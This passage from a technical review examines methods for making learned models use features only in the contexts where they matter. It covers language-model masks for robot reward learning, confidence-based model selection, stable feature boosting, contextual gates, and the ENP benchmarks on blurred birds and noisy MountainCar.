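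With correct masks, both methods beat the baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, implicit masking still matched or beat it, while explicit masking did poorly, especially with many demonstrations. The paper's main claim is that Masked IRL does up to 15% better than earlier methods with up to 4.7 times less data, though the results section gives 4.7 as an average. The 4.7 figure compares Masked IRL with the baseline without masks. Explicit masking needed at most 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL, so most of the saving seems to come from having a mask at all.

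According to the paper, explicit masking gives poor results because wrong masks delete useful numbers. However, its separate measurements of mask accuracy, from a test with six simple preferences, don't show such deletions when instructions are clear. In this table, precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask keeps.

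| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o never dropped a number that mattered, although about a fifth of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. The harmful deletions may have come from preferences that combine several features, for which the paper reports no mask accuracy. The model may also have treated the zeros as actual positions, since zero is a valid position here.

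Keeping an irrelevant number was the worse mistake in the two-context calculation, but it does little harm under implicit masking. The model isn't penalized for using that number, just as it wouldn't be in ordinary training.

For the real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The main measure was regret, the gap in true reward between the best available path and the one the learned reward selects. Compared with the baseline, Masked IRL cut regret by 59.4% with correct masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's. Errors in GPT-4o's masks therefore raised regret by about a third. Masked IRL's rewards also varied less when the team added noise to irrelevant numbers, but this is weaker evidence because training penalized almost the same variation.

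### Clarifying vague instructions

People often leave out part of what they mean. A user may say "Stay away" without naming an object, or just "Table". GPT-5 then receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and suggests one or two complete commands that would explain why the paths differ. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o writes a mask for the new command.

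This step builds on *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model compares a demonstration with the robot's own best attempt and identifies a feature the robot was missing. Without that comparison, the language model proposed many irrelevant features, such as the robot's position relative to every object in the room. In one simulated task where the robot had to keep coffee away from a laptop, the comparison raised the score from 0.53 to 0.90 out of a possible 1.

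Hwang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on six preferences, which were to approach or avoid the table, the laptop or the person. Its suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 42% of the time if the two kinds of vague instruction were equally common, since one leaves three objects to choose from and the other leaves two directions. Clarification made the masks more precise but slightly lowered their recall, although Hwang and colleagues claim in a caption that it improved every measure. Recall probably fell because a wrong guess about the object produces a mask for the wrong object.

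Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the baseline with vague instructions, but the two differed in both masks and instructions. The comparison also somewhat favors Masked IRL, because the team ran GPT-5 five times and trained the reward models on the clarifications from the most accurate run. Someone using the method wouldn't know which run that was. Clarification also requires a demonstration, so it can't help with a vague instruction given without one.

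### What language models save and what they get wrong

Language models save people a lot of time in specifying which features matter. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to pick the relevant objects and colours for tasks such as fetching something to drink water out of, choosing from 29 objects and 81 colours or textures. People spent much less time when they corrected a list drafted by GPT-4, and the resulting robots did about as well. Correcting a draft is a sensible compromise for a practitioner who worries about wrong masks.

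Some human work remains. The features need names, and a robot that works from camera images needs another model to supply them. In that study's real-robot trials, most failures happened because this model found an object but couldn't describe it properly. Masked IRL's prompt also contains advice that only an expert could write, such as which axis of the gripper points upwards. The expert writes this advice once per robot, whereas ENP's annotators must mark every example in their sample.

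Language models also make different mistakes from methods that learn a mask from data. *TransMASK* (2026) learns a mask while the robot learns to imitate demonstrations, and in a small dataset it may keep irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the actions. GPT-4o's masks can't pick up these chance correlations, because it writes them without access to the demonstrations. For the same reason, it can't detect a preference that the user never mentioned.

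*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a robot to throw away a can and expects it to steer around any electronics. A mask based on the request alone would hide a laptop on the floor from the robot. The system looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ even though their masks are the same, and asks GPT-4 what unspoken preference might explain the difference. If GPT-4 spreads its probability over several explanations, the system asks the user. The version that never asks the user tended to do better than masks based on the request alone, but its gains were statistically significant in only four of nine simulated tasks.

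A mask also can't add a feature that is missing from the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which lets a language model add features and broaden them (from laptops to all electronics, for example) as well as mask them. In a simple navigation test, a version that only masked features scored a perfect 1.00 when the task required only masking, but 0.43 when it also required a new feature. FLEX scored 1.00 in both cases. It queries the language model about each feature separately, which gave more consistent masks than requesting the whole mask at once, as Masked IRL does.

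FLEX still fails on personal or counterintuitive preferences, because it relies on the language model to predict what people usually want. Human annotators who don't know the user would have the same problem. But a language model may make the same mistake on every similar instruction, and checking whether repeated queries agree would not reveal it. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates and letting people correct the masks.

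Finally, a yes-or-no mask doesn't capture how much a feature matters. FLEX uses "Stay even further away from the laptop" only to identify which features matter and ignores "even further". *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead models how the context changes a feature's effect on the reward, and learns this from people's choices between alternatives. This is more expressive than a mask, but people again have to do some of the work.

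### Why instructions are easier than traffic

An instruction is an unusually convenient context. It often names the relevant object, so writing the mask is close to translating the instruction, and the same mask works for the whole path. The user also decides what counts as relevant, so a clear instruction leaves little to work out.

In driving, the right mask can change within seconds, such as when the car approaches a crosswalk where the next lane's speed matters. Nobody describes the scene to the language model, so it would have to get these facts from a camera or a map. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses language in simulated driving for a simpler problem, in which a person still says what matters. When the person steers away from a traffic cone, the car also leaves the centre of its lane, and the person's words help show that the cone was the reason.

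*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) comes closer to what traffic requires, because its system reassesses relevance in each new scene. It infers from demonstrations with a paintbrush that the user is packing art supplies, and later treats modelling clay as relevant although the clay looks nothing like a brush. The user's aim stays the same while the objects change.

A similar approach to traffic might start with a written rule, such as that a neighbouring car's braking matters near a crosswalk. A language model could apply the rule to descriptions of recorded scenes, and ENP's feature predictor could learn from the resulting masks, so the car wouldn't have to run the language model. None of these robot studies tests this. A test should compare the masks with human ones separately for each kind of scene, because a rule that mentions only crosswalks would hide the same braking when a child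 runs into the road elsewhere.

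## Choosing features without feature annotations

A driving system that got its masks from a language model would still depend on an outside judgement about which features matter. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model can't become reliable in every context unless its training includes extra information about the contexts. Their evidence is that existing methods fail without this information, including methods that collect more data wherever a model is uncertain.

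These failures leave open whether another method could succeed. Three methods from 2023 don't need feature annotations. One relies on the confidence of several models, another on unlabelled data from where the model will be used, and the third on recorded facts about the context.

### Choosing between models by confidence

Models trained in different ways often fail on different examples. In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared two classifiers on Waterbirds, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains a model, finds the examples it got wrong, and trains again with more weight on those.

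| Group | Ordinary training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

The ordinary model is almost four points better than JTT when the background matches the bird, but JTT is more than ten points better when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues' method, COSMOS, keeps both models and chooses between them without knowing which group a photograph belongs to.

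A model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. For model $i$ with raw scores $f_i(x)$, this is

$$C_i(x) = \max_y\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_i(x)/\alpha_i\big)_y,$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and the temperature $\alpha_i$ makes the model more or less confident without changing its answer. COSMOS sorts the test inputs into clusters of similar ones, with about 50 inputs in each. For each cluster $c$, it selects the model with the highest average confidence,

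$$i^*(c) = \arg\max_i\ \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{x\in c} C_i(x),$$

and that model labels the whole cluster. A simpler version skips the clusters and uses the most confident model for each input.

Comparing confidences makes sense only if 90% confidence means the same thing for every model. Chen and colleagues therefore calibrate the models on held-out training data. They sort each model's predictions into ten bins by confidence and measure the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. For each model, they find the temperature that minimises this gap. They then adjust the other models' temperatures to bring their gaps as close as possible to the largest one that remains. This makes the models about equally miscalibrated, but one could still be overconfident and another underconfident, which would bias the choice between them.

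They tested COSMOS on four datasets, using two or three models on each:

- Waterbirds.
- CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading cue.
- MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs when the furniture around them is new.
- MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and negation words are the misleading cue.

The main measure was regret, which is how many percentage points a method falls below the best single model for each group, averaged over the groups.

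| Dataset | Best single model | Average of the models' scores | COSMOS without clusters | COSMOS with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| CelebA | 6.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| MetaShift | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| MultiNLI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

On the three image datasets, COSMOS with clusters also had the highest accuracy averaged over a range of test sets, beating the best single model by 1.0 to 1.4 points.

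Confidence alone helped little on the image datasets. With two models and two classes, picking the more confident model always gives the same answer as averaging their scores, because the stronger score outweighs the weaker one. This is why the two methods had identical results on MetaShift, so the gain there came from clustering. On Waterbirds, every cluster size from 5 to 500 worked better than no clustering. On MultiNLI, clustering didn't help because the clusters didn't match the groups.

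### When the shortcut model is confidently wrong

COSMOS works if the model that uses a shortcut becomes less confident when the shortcut misleads it. To see when this happens, suppose a clear view of a bird gives 90% confidence in its type, a blurred view gives 60%, and a forest background gives 95% confidence that the bird is a landbird. A "shape" model uses only the bird, a "background" model uses only the background, and a "mixed" model adds up the evidence from both.

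| Photograph | Shape model | Other model | COSMOS uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear waterbird in a forest | Waterbird, 90% | Mixed: landbird, 68% | Shape model, correctly |
| Blurred landbird in a forest, shaped like a waterbird | Waterbird, 60% | Mixed: landbird, 93% | Mixed model, correctly |
| Clear waterbird in a forest | Waterbird, 90% | Background: landbird, 95% | Background model, wrongly |

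In the first two rows, COSMOS ignores the background when the bird is clear and uses it when the bird is blurred, without labels for either context. This is possible because the mixed model's confidence drops when the bird and the background indicate different labels.

The background model is just as confident when the bird doesn't match the background. Calibration doesn't expose the problem, because the model is right 95% of the time on held-out training data. Clustering doesn't expose it either. In a cluster of 50 clearly visible waterbirds in forests, the background model's average confidence is still 95%, so COSMOS gets all 50 wrong. Averaging doesn't help because it removes only random noise, and every photograph here has the same error.

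The ordinary model in Chen and colleagues' comparison correctly classified about 77% of waterbirds on land. It must therefore have used the bird as well as the background, which probably helps explain why COSMOS did well. Chen and colleagues also warn that COSMOS won't help when the models are all alike, and they advise against using it where the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or gender.

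### Relearning a feature from unlabelled data

New data, even without labels, might reveal that a cue's relation to the label has changed, which calibration on old data can't do. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) call a feature stable if it predicts the label in the same way in every domain, and unstable if its relation to the label differs between domains. A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), uses the stable features to work out how the unstable ones relate to the label in a new domain.

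SFB first trains a predictor on the stable features, using labelled data from several domains and a penalty such as the one in IRM. In the new domain, this predictor assigns a label, called a pseudo-label, to every input in an unlabelled batch. SFB then trains a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features.

Some of the pseudo-labels are wrong, so the second classifier needs correcting. Let the label $y$ be 0 or 1, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of correct pseudo-labels in the two classes. Let $r(u)$ be the share of inputs with unstable feature value $u$ that have pseudo-label 1. If the two kinds of feature are independent once the label is known, errors in the pseudo-labels don't depend on $u$, and

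$$P(y=1\mid u) = \frac{r(u)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

SFB can estimate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ without labels, because a calibrated predictor's probabilities show how often its guesses are right. It then combines the two predictions. Writing $s$ for the stable features and $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ for $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the rule is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(y=1\mid s,u) = \mathrm{logit}\,P(y=1\mid s)+\mathrm{logit}\,P(y=1\mid u)-\mathrm{logit}\,P(y=1).$$

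The last term is there because both predictions already include the label's base rate, which should count only once.

Suppose the classes are equally common and the stable predictor is right 70% of the time in each. If 66% of the pseudo-labels are 1 for some value of the unstable feature, the corrected probability of class 1 is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.40, or 90%. If the stable features of an input with that value give a 70% probability of class 1, the odds are 7 to 3 from the stable features and 9 to 1 from the unstable one. Multiplying them gives odds of 21 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

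The base rate can greatly change the combined prediction. If class 1 made up 80% of the data, the same predictions of 70% and 90% would combine to only 84%, because the stable prediction of 70% would be below the base rate and therefore evidence against class 1.

The stable predictor doesn't have to be very accurate, but a weak one needs much more data. The correction multiplies sampling error in $r(u)$ by 2.5 when the predictor is 70% accurate and by 10 when it is 55% accurate.

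Eastwood and colleagues tested SFB on coloured handwritten digits. The model had to tell low digits from high ones, and the digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time. Colour was more reliable than shape in training but usually indicated the wrong label in the test domain. Accuracy there was 27.9% with ordinary training, 69.7% with IRM and 88.1% with SFB, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test data. SFB had learned to use the colour in reverse, which a mask can't do. A single round of pseudo-labels without correction or calibration reached only 78.0%.

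Training an entire IRM network on its own pseudo-labels also worked well when colour was a strong cue in either direction. When colour carried little or no information, the network's accuracy dropped to about 63%, while SFB's stayed close to 70%.

In the digit experiment, Eastwood and colleagues still used labelled data from the test domain to choose the training settings. This is the usual practice for this benchmark, but they admit it is far from ideal.

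On PACS, a set of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added between 2.1 and 2.9 points with settings chosen without using the test domain. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, SFB got 90.3%, while ordinary training and IRM both got 90.2%. A lower learning rate and a shorter training run had already raised the scores of those two methods by about 20 points.

### When the two kinds of feature are not independent

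The combination rule counts shared evidence twice. Suppose that in the new domain the stable feature is a copy of the unstable one with a quarter of its values flipped. The unstable feature is still right 90% of the time and the stable one 70%, but the stable feature adds no information beyond what the unstable one provides.

| | Independent given the label | Stable feature is a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
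| Share of pseudo-labels that are 1 | 66% | 75% |
| Corrected prediction from the unstable feature | 90% | 112.5%, cut to 100% |
| Combined prediction | 95% | 100% |
| True probability | 95% | 90% |

Even with the correct 90% for the unstable feature, the rule would give 95% instead of 90%. The correction makes this worse because the pseudo-labels now agree with the unstable feature too often, and SFB ends up predicting with certainty an answer that is wrong 10% of the time.

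Dependence isn't always this harmful. In a synthetic test where the stable feature directly affected the unstable one, SFB still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the dependence was weak in the test domain, or that SFB needs less than full independence. They also argue informally that the correction usually helps despite dependence.

Another of their examples shows that some assumption is necessary. Two features, $s$ and $u$, are independent coin flips. In one world, the label is 1 only when both are 1. In the other, it is 1 only when $s$ is 1 and $u$ is 0. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and $s$ predicts the label equally well, but $u$ relates to the label in opposite ways.

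No method can tell these worlds apart using only unlabelled inputs and a stable predictor. SFB would treat $u$ as uninformative in both worlds. When $s$ is 1, it would leave the prediction at 50%, although $u$ determines the answer.

### Gates that respond to recorded context

Sometimes the context is already recorded, such as a patient's age or the distance to the next crosswalk on a map. Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates*, train a network that uses such context variables to choose features. The method needs context variables for every input, but it learns which features to use from the ordinary labels alone.

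Each feature passes through a gate that multiplies it by a number from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). A small network, the hypernetwork, takes the context variables $z$ and outputs a value $\mu_d(z)$ for each feature $d$. During training, the gate is

$$g_d(z) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu_d(z)+\varepsilon_d)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_d$ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A gate that could only be open or closed would give training nothing to adjust gradually. The noise makes the chance of a gate being open change smoothly with $\mu_d$. After training, the method switches the noise off.

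The prediction model receives the gated features, and both networks learn together by minimising

$$\ell\big(f(x\odot g(z)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_d F\!\left(\frac{\mu_d(z)}{\sigma}\right).$$

$F(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, so the sum is the expected number of gates that are at least partly open. The penalty closes the gates of features that don't reduce the prediction loss enough. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, lowering $\mu_d$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the penalty by about 0.04. To keep its gate open in a given context, a feature therefore has to reduce the prediction loss there by more than 0.04.

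A weighted version of the method also multiplies each feature by a number that depends on the context. This number can be negative, so a feature's effect can change direction between contexts. In housing data with location as the context, the weighted version learned that a nearby subway raises prices in the city centre and lowers them on the outskirts.

Sristi and colleagues also analysed gates that ignore context. In a linear model, the best setting for such a gate is the average of the best settings across contexts. If a feature matters only in the 2% of inputs near crosswalks, its gate would be open about 2% of the time, so the model would hardly use the feature even there.

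One of their synthetic tests had 1,000 examples, 25 features and four contexts, with only two features mattering in each context. They scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect model. An ordinary network that received the context as an extra input scored 0.34. The gated network scored 0.87 and the weighted version over 0.99, each keeping two features per context. The ordinary network had the same information, so its low score fits Ghosal and colleagues' chicken-and-egg argument.

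The results on real data are more mixed.

| Data | Context | Ordinary model given the context | Gates | Weighted gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 4s and 9s (accuracy) | Angle | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Heart disease (accuracy) | Age and gender | 83.9% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| House prices ($R^2$) | Location | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The housing comparison overstates the gates' advantage, because the price model was linear and couldn't combine location with the other features. Contextual LASSO, an earlier method that lets location change the weights of a linear model, is a fairer baseline, and it scored 0.46. For heart disease, gates without context scored 87.9% when age and gender were ordinary inputs. The weighted gates beat that by less than the variation between test runs.

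When training examples were scarce, one gated network also did better on the rotated digits than eight separate networks, one for each angle. Separate classifiers for each context (ICC) also struggle with few examples.

In another experiment, the context was time. Mice reached for food after hearing a tone, and the model had to predict from the activity of 342 neurons whether each attempt succeeded. An earlier study had trained 7,866 separate classifiers, one for each combination of neuron and time window. A single gated model matched that study's main findings, including the finding that about 12% of the neurons signalled the outcome.

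Sristi and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the difficulty of choosing $\lambda$, but two others matter more for contextual reliability. The first is that the context affects the prediction only through its effect on the features. This suits variables that are contextual in Turney's sense, but a crosswalk is informative by itself, so a driving model would also need it as an ordinary input.

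The second is that the gates open for features that are informative in the training data, whether or not they are reliable. Suppose the context variable for Waterbirds recorded whether each photograph was blurred. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so using the background would probably lower the average loss even for clear photographs, and its gate would stay open. An annotator would know that the background does not change what kind of bird is in the photograph.

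### Whether context annotation is necessary

Eastwood and colleagues' coin-flip example supports a weak form of Ghosal and colleagues' claim, that unlabelled data can't determine what a feature means without some further assumption or information. That doesn't mean people have to annotate contexts or features. SFB instead assumes independence, and COSMOS assumes that the right model for an input is also the most confident one. When these assumptions hold, the methods can avoid all the annotation that ENP would need.

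Ghosal and colleagues found that methods for collecting data where a model is uncertain did badly, which they attribute to poor uncertainty estimates when contexts are hidden. COSMOS, from a paper that shares an author (Amrith Setlur) with theirs, relies on confidence and did well. The findings are compatible because COSMOS only needs to rank a few models on the same inputs. Its four datasets also don't deliberately include contexts, such as blurred birds, in which the misleading cue becomes the best evidence. None of the three 2023 methods was compared with ENP, so nobody has measured how much accuracy the annotations add.

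Calling these methods annotation-free is also a slight overstatement. Chen and colleagues took JTT's training settings from its original paper, and they say that this kind of research usually uses labelled data from the target distribution to choose such settings. SFB needs to know which domain each training example came from. The gates need context variables, which amount to context labels when someone has to record them by hand.

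| Method | Needed for training | Needed at test time | Can the context change with every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | Calibrated models that fail in different places | Similar inputs to form clusters | Yes, if the clusters separate the contexts |
| SFB | Labelled data from several domains and a calibrated stable predictor | An unlabelled batch from one domain | No |
| Contextual gates | Context variables for every example | Context variables for the input | Yes |

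SFB is the least suited to a context that keeps changing, because it learns only one meaning for each unstable feature per batch. If the two-bit cue appears alongside a stable feature in a batch drawn equally from contexts A and B, the cue's two meanings cancel out and SFB gives it no weight. If 80% of the batch comes from A, SFB learns to follow the cue, which misleads it in B. Sorting the batch by context first would solve this but requires knowing the contexts. SFB is therefore much better suited to a model that moves to a new hospital, where the context stays the same, than to a car that passes a crosswalk every few minutes.

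COSMOS can handle a mixture of contexts, but a car can't wait for 50 similar scenes before it brakes. The car could compare each new scene with clusters stored from earlier drives, although Chen and colleagues tested only clusters made from the test set. Choosing a model separately for each scene would avoid the wait but lose most of the gain they found on images.

Contextual gates fit the driving example best. A map could supply the distance to the next crosswalk, and the gate on the neighbouring car's speed could open as that distance shrank. But training minimises average loss, so if crosswalks are rare, the gate may never learn to open. A practitioner could give crosswalk scenes more weight in training and annotate a few hundred scenes to check that the gates open and close where they should.

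## Testing on corrupted bird images and a noisy control task

To test whether feature annotations help in practice, Ghosal and colleagues built two benchmarks. One adds corrupted bird images to Waterbirds, and the other adds noise to a simple control task about a car in a valley. In each, a feature that a model should normally ignore becomes useful in one context.

### Blurred birds

Corrupted Waterbirds applies a random crop of 30% of the image and a heavy blur to 5% of the birds. For those birds, the background is the best evidence left, but the model should still ignore the background when the bird is clear.

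Ghosal and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with each method and reported its accuracy on the worst group, counting clear and corrupted birds separately.

| Method | Context information in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | None | 67% |
| Group DRO | None | 60% |
| conDRO | True context of every photograph | 73% |
| ENP with true contexts | True context of every photograph | 73% |
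| ENP | Annotations on 10% of photographs | 72.8% |

The gain of around 6% in image classification mentioned in the paper's introduction is ENP's lead over ERM. ENP only matches conDRO, but it does so with a tenth of the annotations. Using predicted contexts instead of true ones lowers ENP's score by only 0.2 points.

conDRO could save as much annotation as ENP, because ENP's feature predictor could label the context of every training photograph for it. At 99.9% accuracy, the predictor would mislabel only about five photographs if the training set has the standard 4,795.

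### Why group DRO fell below ordinary training

Group DRO does much better than ERM on standard Waterbirds, so its last place here is surprising. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a method can't ignore the context, but they don't explain step by step why Group DRO fails.

This is probably because blurred birds, like the crosswalks in the driving example, are too rare to affect any group's average much. On this dataset, the group with the highest loss is usually waterbirds on land. About 95% of those birds are clear, so the network improves on this group by ignoring the background, which makes it worse at blurred birds on matching backgrounds. If it gets 90% of clear waterbirds on water right but only 65% of blurred ones, the average for that group is still almost 89%, so group DRO does little to correct the problem.

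ERM relies more on the background than group DRO does, so it probably does well on blurred birds with matching backgrounds and worst on clear waterbirds on land. If so, the two methods do worst on different kinds of images, and group DRO's lowest result is below ERM's. This explanation is a guess, because the paper reports only the lowest figure for each method.

Chance may also have contributed. If a test group has 640 waterbirds on water and 32 of them are blurred, each blurred bird accounts for about three percentage points of the accuracy on blurred birds. A measured accuracy of 60% on those 32 birds would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. The paper gives no error ranges for the bird results.

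### The two groups left out of the score

The score covers only six of the eight groups, and leaving out the other two determines which strategy scores highest. Ghosal and colleagues excluded blurred birds on misleading backgrounds (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) because they considered the correct label impossible to identify.

In a hypothetical example, a model can recognise 90% of clear birds and 65% of blurred birds by their shape. It can use shape for every image, use the background for every image, or switch from shape to background when the bird is blurred.

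| Photographs | Always shape | Always background | Switch when blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, matching background | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Clear bird, misleading background | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Blurred bird, matching background | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Blurred bird, misleading background (excluded) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| **Worst scored group** | 65% | 0% | 90% |
| **Worst of all groups** | 65% | 0% | 0% |

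Switching scores 25 points higher on the scored groups, but its worst-group accuracy is zero if all eight groups are counted. Birds and backgrounds are uncorrelated in the test set, so the background helps identify a blurred bird only after the photographs with misleading backgrounds are removed. By the paper's formal definition, the best robust predictor over all eight groups would ignore the background for blurred birds too. The background would then be spurious in both contexts, and the benchmark would no longer test contextual reliability.

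The exclusion is still defensible, because a model isn't necessarily bad if it mislabels a photograph in which nothing reveals the right label. But with the exclusion, the result supports only the narrower claim that ENP uses the background for blurred birds when the background happens to be right.

A better score for blurred birds would be a rule's average accuracy over a stated mix of backgrounds. If 95% of the birds had matching backgrounds, the switching rule would get 95% right, compared with 65% for the shape rule. If only half did, the switching rule would get 50% right, and the shape rule would be better.

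ENP also had an advantage over conDRO at test time, because its masks used the dataset's true outlines of the birds. Its 72.8% accuracy might be lower with predicted outlines, which could cut off a beak or leave a strip of water visible. The masks may also make the bird's silhouette stand out, because they cover everything else with noise. ENP needed outlines for the training photographs as well, which the 10% annotation budget doesn't include.

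### Imitators that copy the previous action

The second benchmark comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded moment as a training example, with what the expert saw as the input and the expert's action as the label.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described how extra information can make such a model worse. Their example is a car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model doesn't brake because the light is off. A model with the dashboard hidden has to watch for pedestrians instead, and drives well.

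This is causal confusion, in which a model treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a widespread form called the copycat problem, in which the misleading feature is the previous action. Experts often repeat an action for many steps. If an expert changes action three times in a 140-step attempt, a model that always repeats the expert's previous action matches the expert on 136 of the last 139 steps, or 98%. When the model acts on its own, it never changes its action.

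Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a video-game environment. A model that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one that didn't. But when the models drove, the one that received past positions covered little more than half the distance the other did and had almost twice as many collisions.

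### Noise that makes the previous action useful

In MountainCar, a standard toy problem, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to take it straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. At each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Each step subtracts one point, and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means the car never reached the goal.

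The correct push depends on the car's position and velocity. At the bottom of the valley, the car should push in the direction it is already moving. de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to these two inputs, and the imitators did worse. In their version, the model should always ignore the previous action.

Noisy MountainCar adds random noise to the velocity the model sees in some of the car's possible states. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, which is also the car's top speed in the standard task. If the car is moving right at 0.03, the noisy velocity has the wrong sign about a third of the time. The expert usually pushes in the direction of travel, so the previous action can show which way the car is going. This helps when the velocity is noisy, just as the background helps when a bird is blurred. Where the velocity is accurate, the previous action adds little, and the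 model may learn to simply repeat it.

### Why the other control methods failed

Ghosal and colleagues ran each method ten times, with a new set of demonstrations for each run.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Imitation without the previous action | −170.4 ± 9.7 |
| Imitation with the previous action | −194 ± 4.6 |
| Policy-execution intervention | −188.3 ± 7.2 |
| Targeted exploration | −195.2 ± 4.2 |
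| conDRO | −188.3 ± 4.3 |
| ENP, 10% annotated | −139.5 ± 13.6 |

If a successful attempt took 140 steps, an average of −194 would mean the car reached the goal in one attempt out of ten. An average of −170.4 would mean it succeeded about half the time, and ENP's average of −139.5 would mean it nearly always succeeded.

Policy-execution intervention is de Haan and colleagues' remedy for causal confusion. It trains one network to work with every possible mask over the inputs (eight masks for three inputs). It then tries different masks in the environment, uses linear regression to estimate how each input affects the return, and keeps the mask with the highest estimated return. On MountainCar without velocity noise, this method reached a return of −137 after 30 attempts.

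The method chooses a single mask for the whole task, so it must either always use the previous action or never use it. Neither is right when the velocity is noisy only in some places. Ghosal and colleagues found that the chosen mask often left out the previous action, and they blame this for the poor result. But that can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary imitation without the previous action scored 18 points higher. Perhaps most masks led to returns near −200, which would make it hard for the regression to tell them apart.

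Targeted exploration trains several imitators and a separate policy that seeks out states where they disagree. It then adds those states, and the expert's actions in them, to the training data. It had the lowest return even though it received extra expert labels. One reason may be that the imitators disagree where a noisy velocity is ambiguous, and more labels can't remove that ambiguity.

For conDRO, Ghosal and colleagues divided the data into 18 groups, one for each combination of current action, previous action and context. They suspect conDRO did badly because a low error on the worst group doesn't guarantee a high return. The choice of groups may also have hurt its performance. Some groups contain only moments in the noisy region when the expert changed action, so repeating the previous action is always wrong in those groups. To do well on them, conDRO has to rely less on the previous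 action in the region where it is useful. These moments resemble the blurred birds on misleading backgrounds, except that they count in training.

### How much the control result shows

ENP's 31-point lead over the best alternative is large, but the paper doesn't specify whether the ranges in the table are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations across ten runs, the lead is almost six standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance, but if they are standard errors, the lead is less than two.

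The feature predictor made no mistakes on validation data, so ENP worked almost as if it had been given the region where the velocity was noisy. A programmer who knew that region could have written the same masks as a simple rule. The experiment therefore supports ENP's second stage, which hides a feature in one place and reveals it in another, much more than its first.

Context labels alone might not have been enough for the second stage. A separate classifier for each context (ICC) would still receive the previous action as input in the region where the velocity is accurate, and could learn to copy it there. ENP's annotations specify that the model shouldn't use the previous action in that region, which it couldn't learn from the expert's recordings alone. This is a better argument for feature annotations than the bird result, although Ghosal and colleagues didn't include ICC in either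 test.

### A checklist for contextual benchmarks

Each of these benchmarks has only two contexts, and a small amount of annotation is enough to tell them apart. Their weaknesses suggest what a better benchmark would need:

1. **The feature helps in one context and hurts in another.** The comparison of blind, plain and informed models can confirm this.
2. **The score covers both contexts.** It should include cases where a usually helpful feature misleads. If some labels can't be recovered, the designers can report those cases separately or state how common they are.
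3. **The context is hard to infer.** A simple detector trained on a few examples should make mistakes, and the designers should report how many. Having several contexts helps, as does making them depend on the contents of a scene and not on an added effect such as blur.

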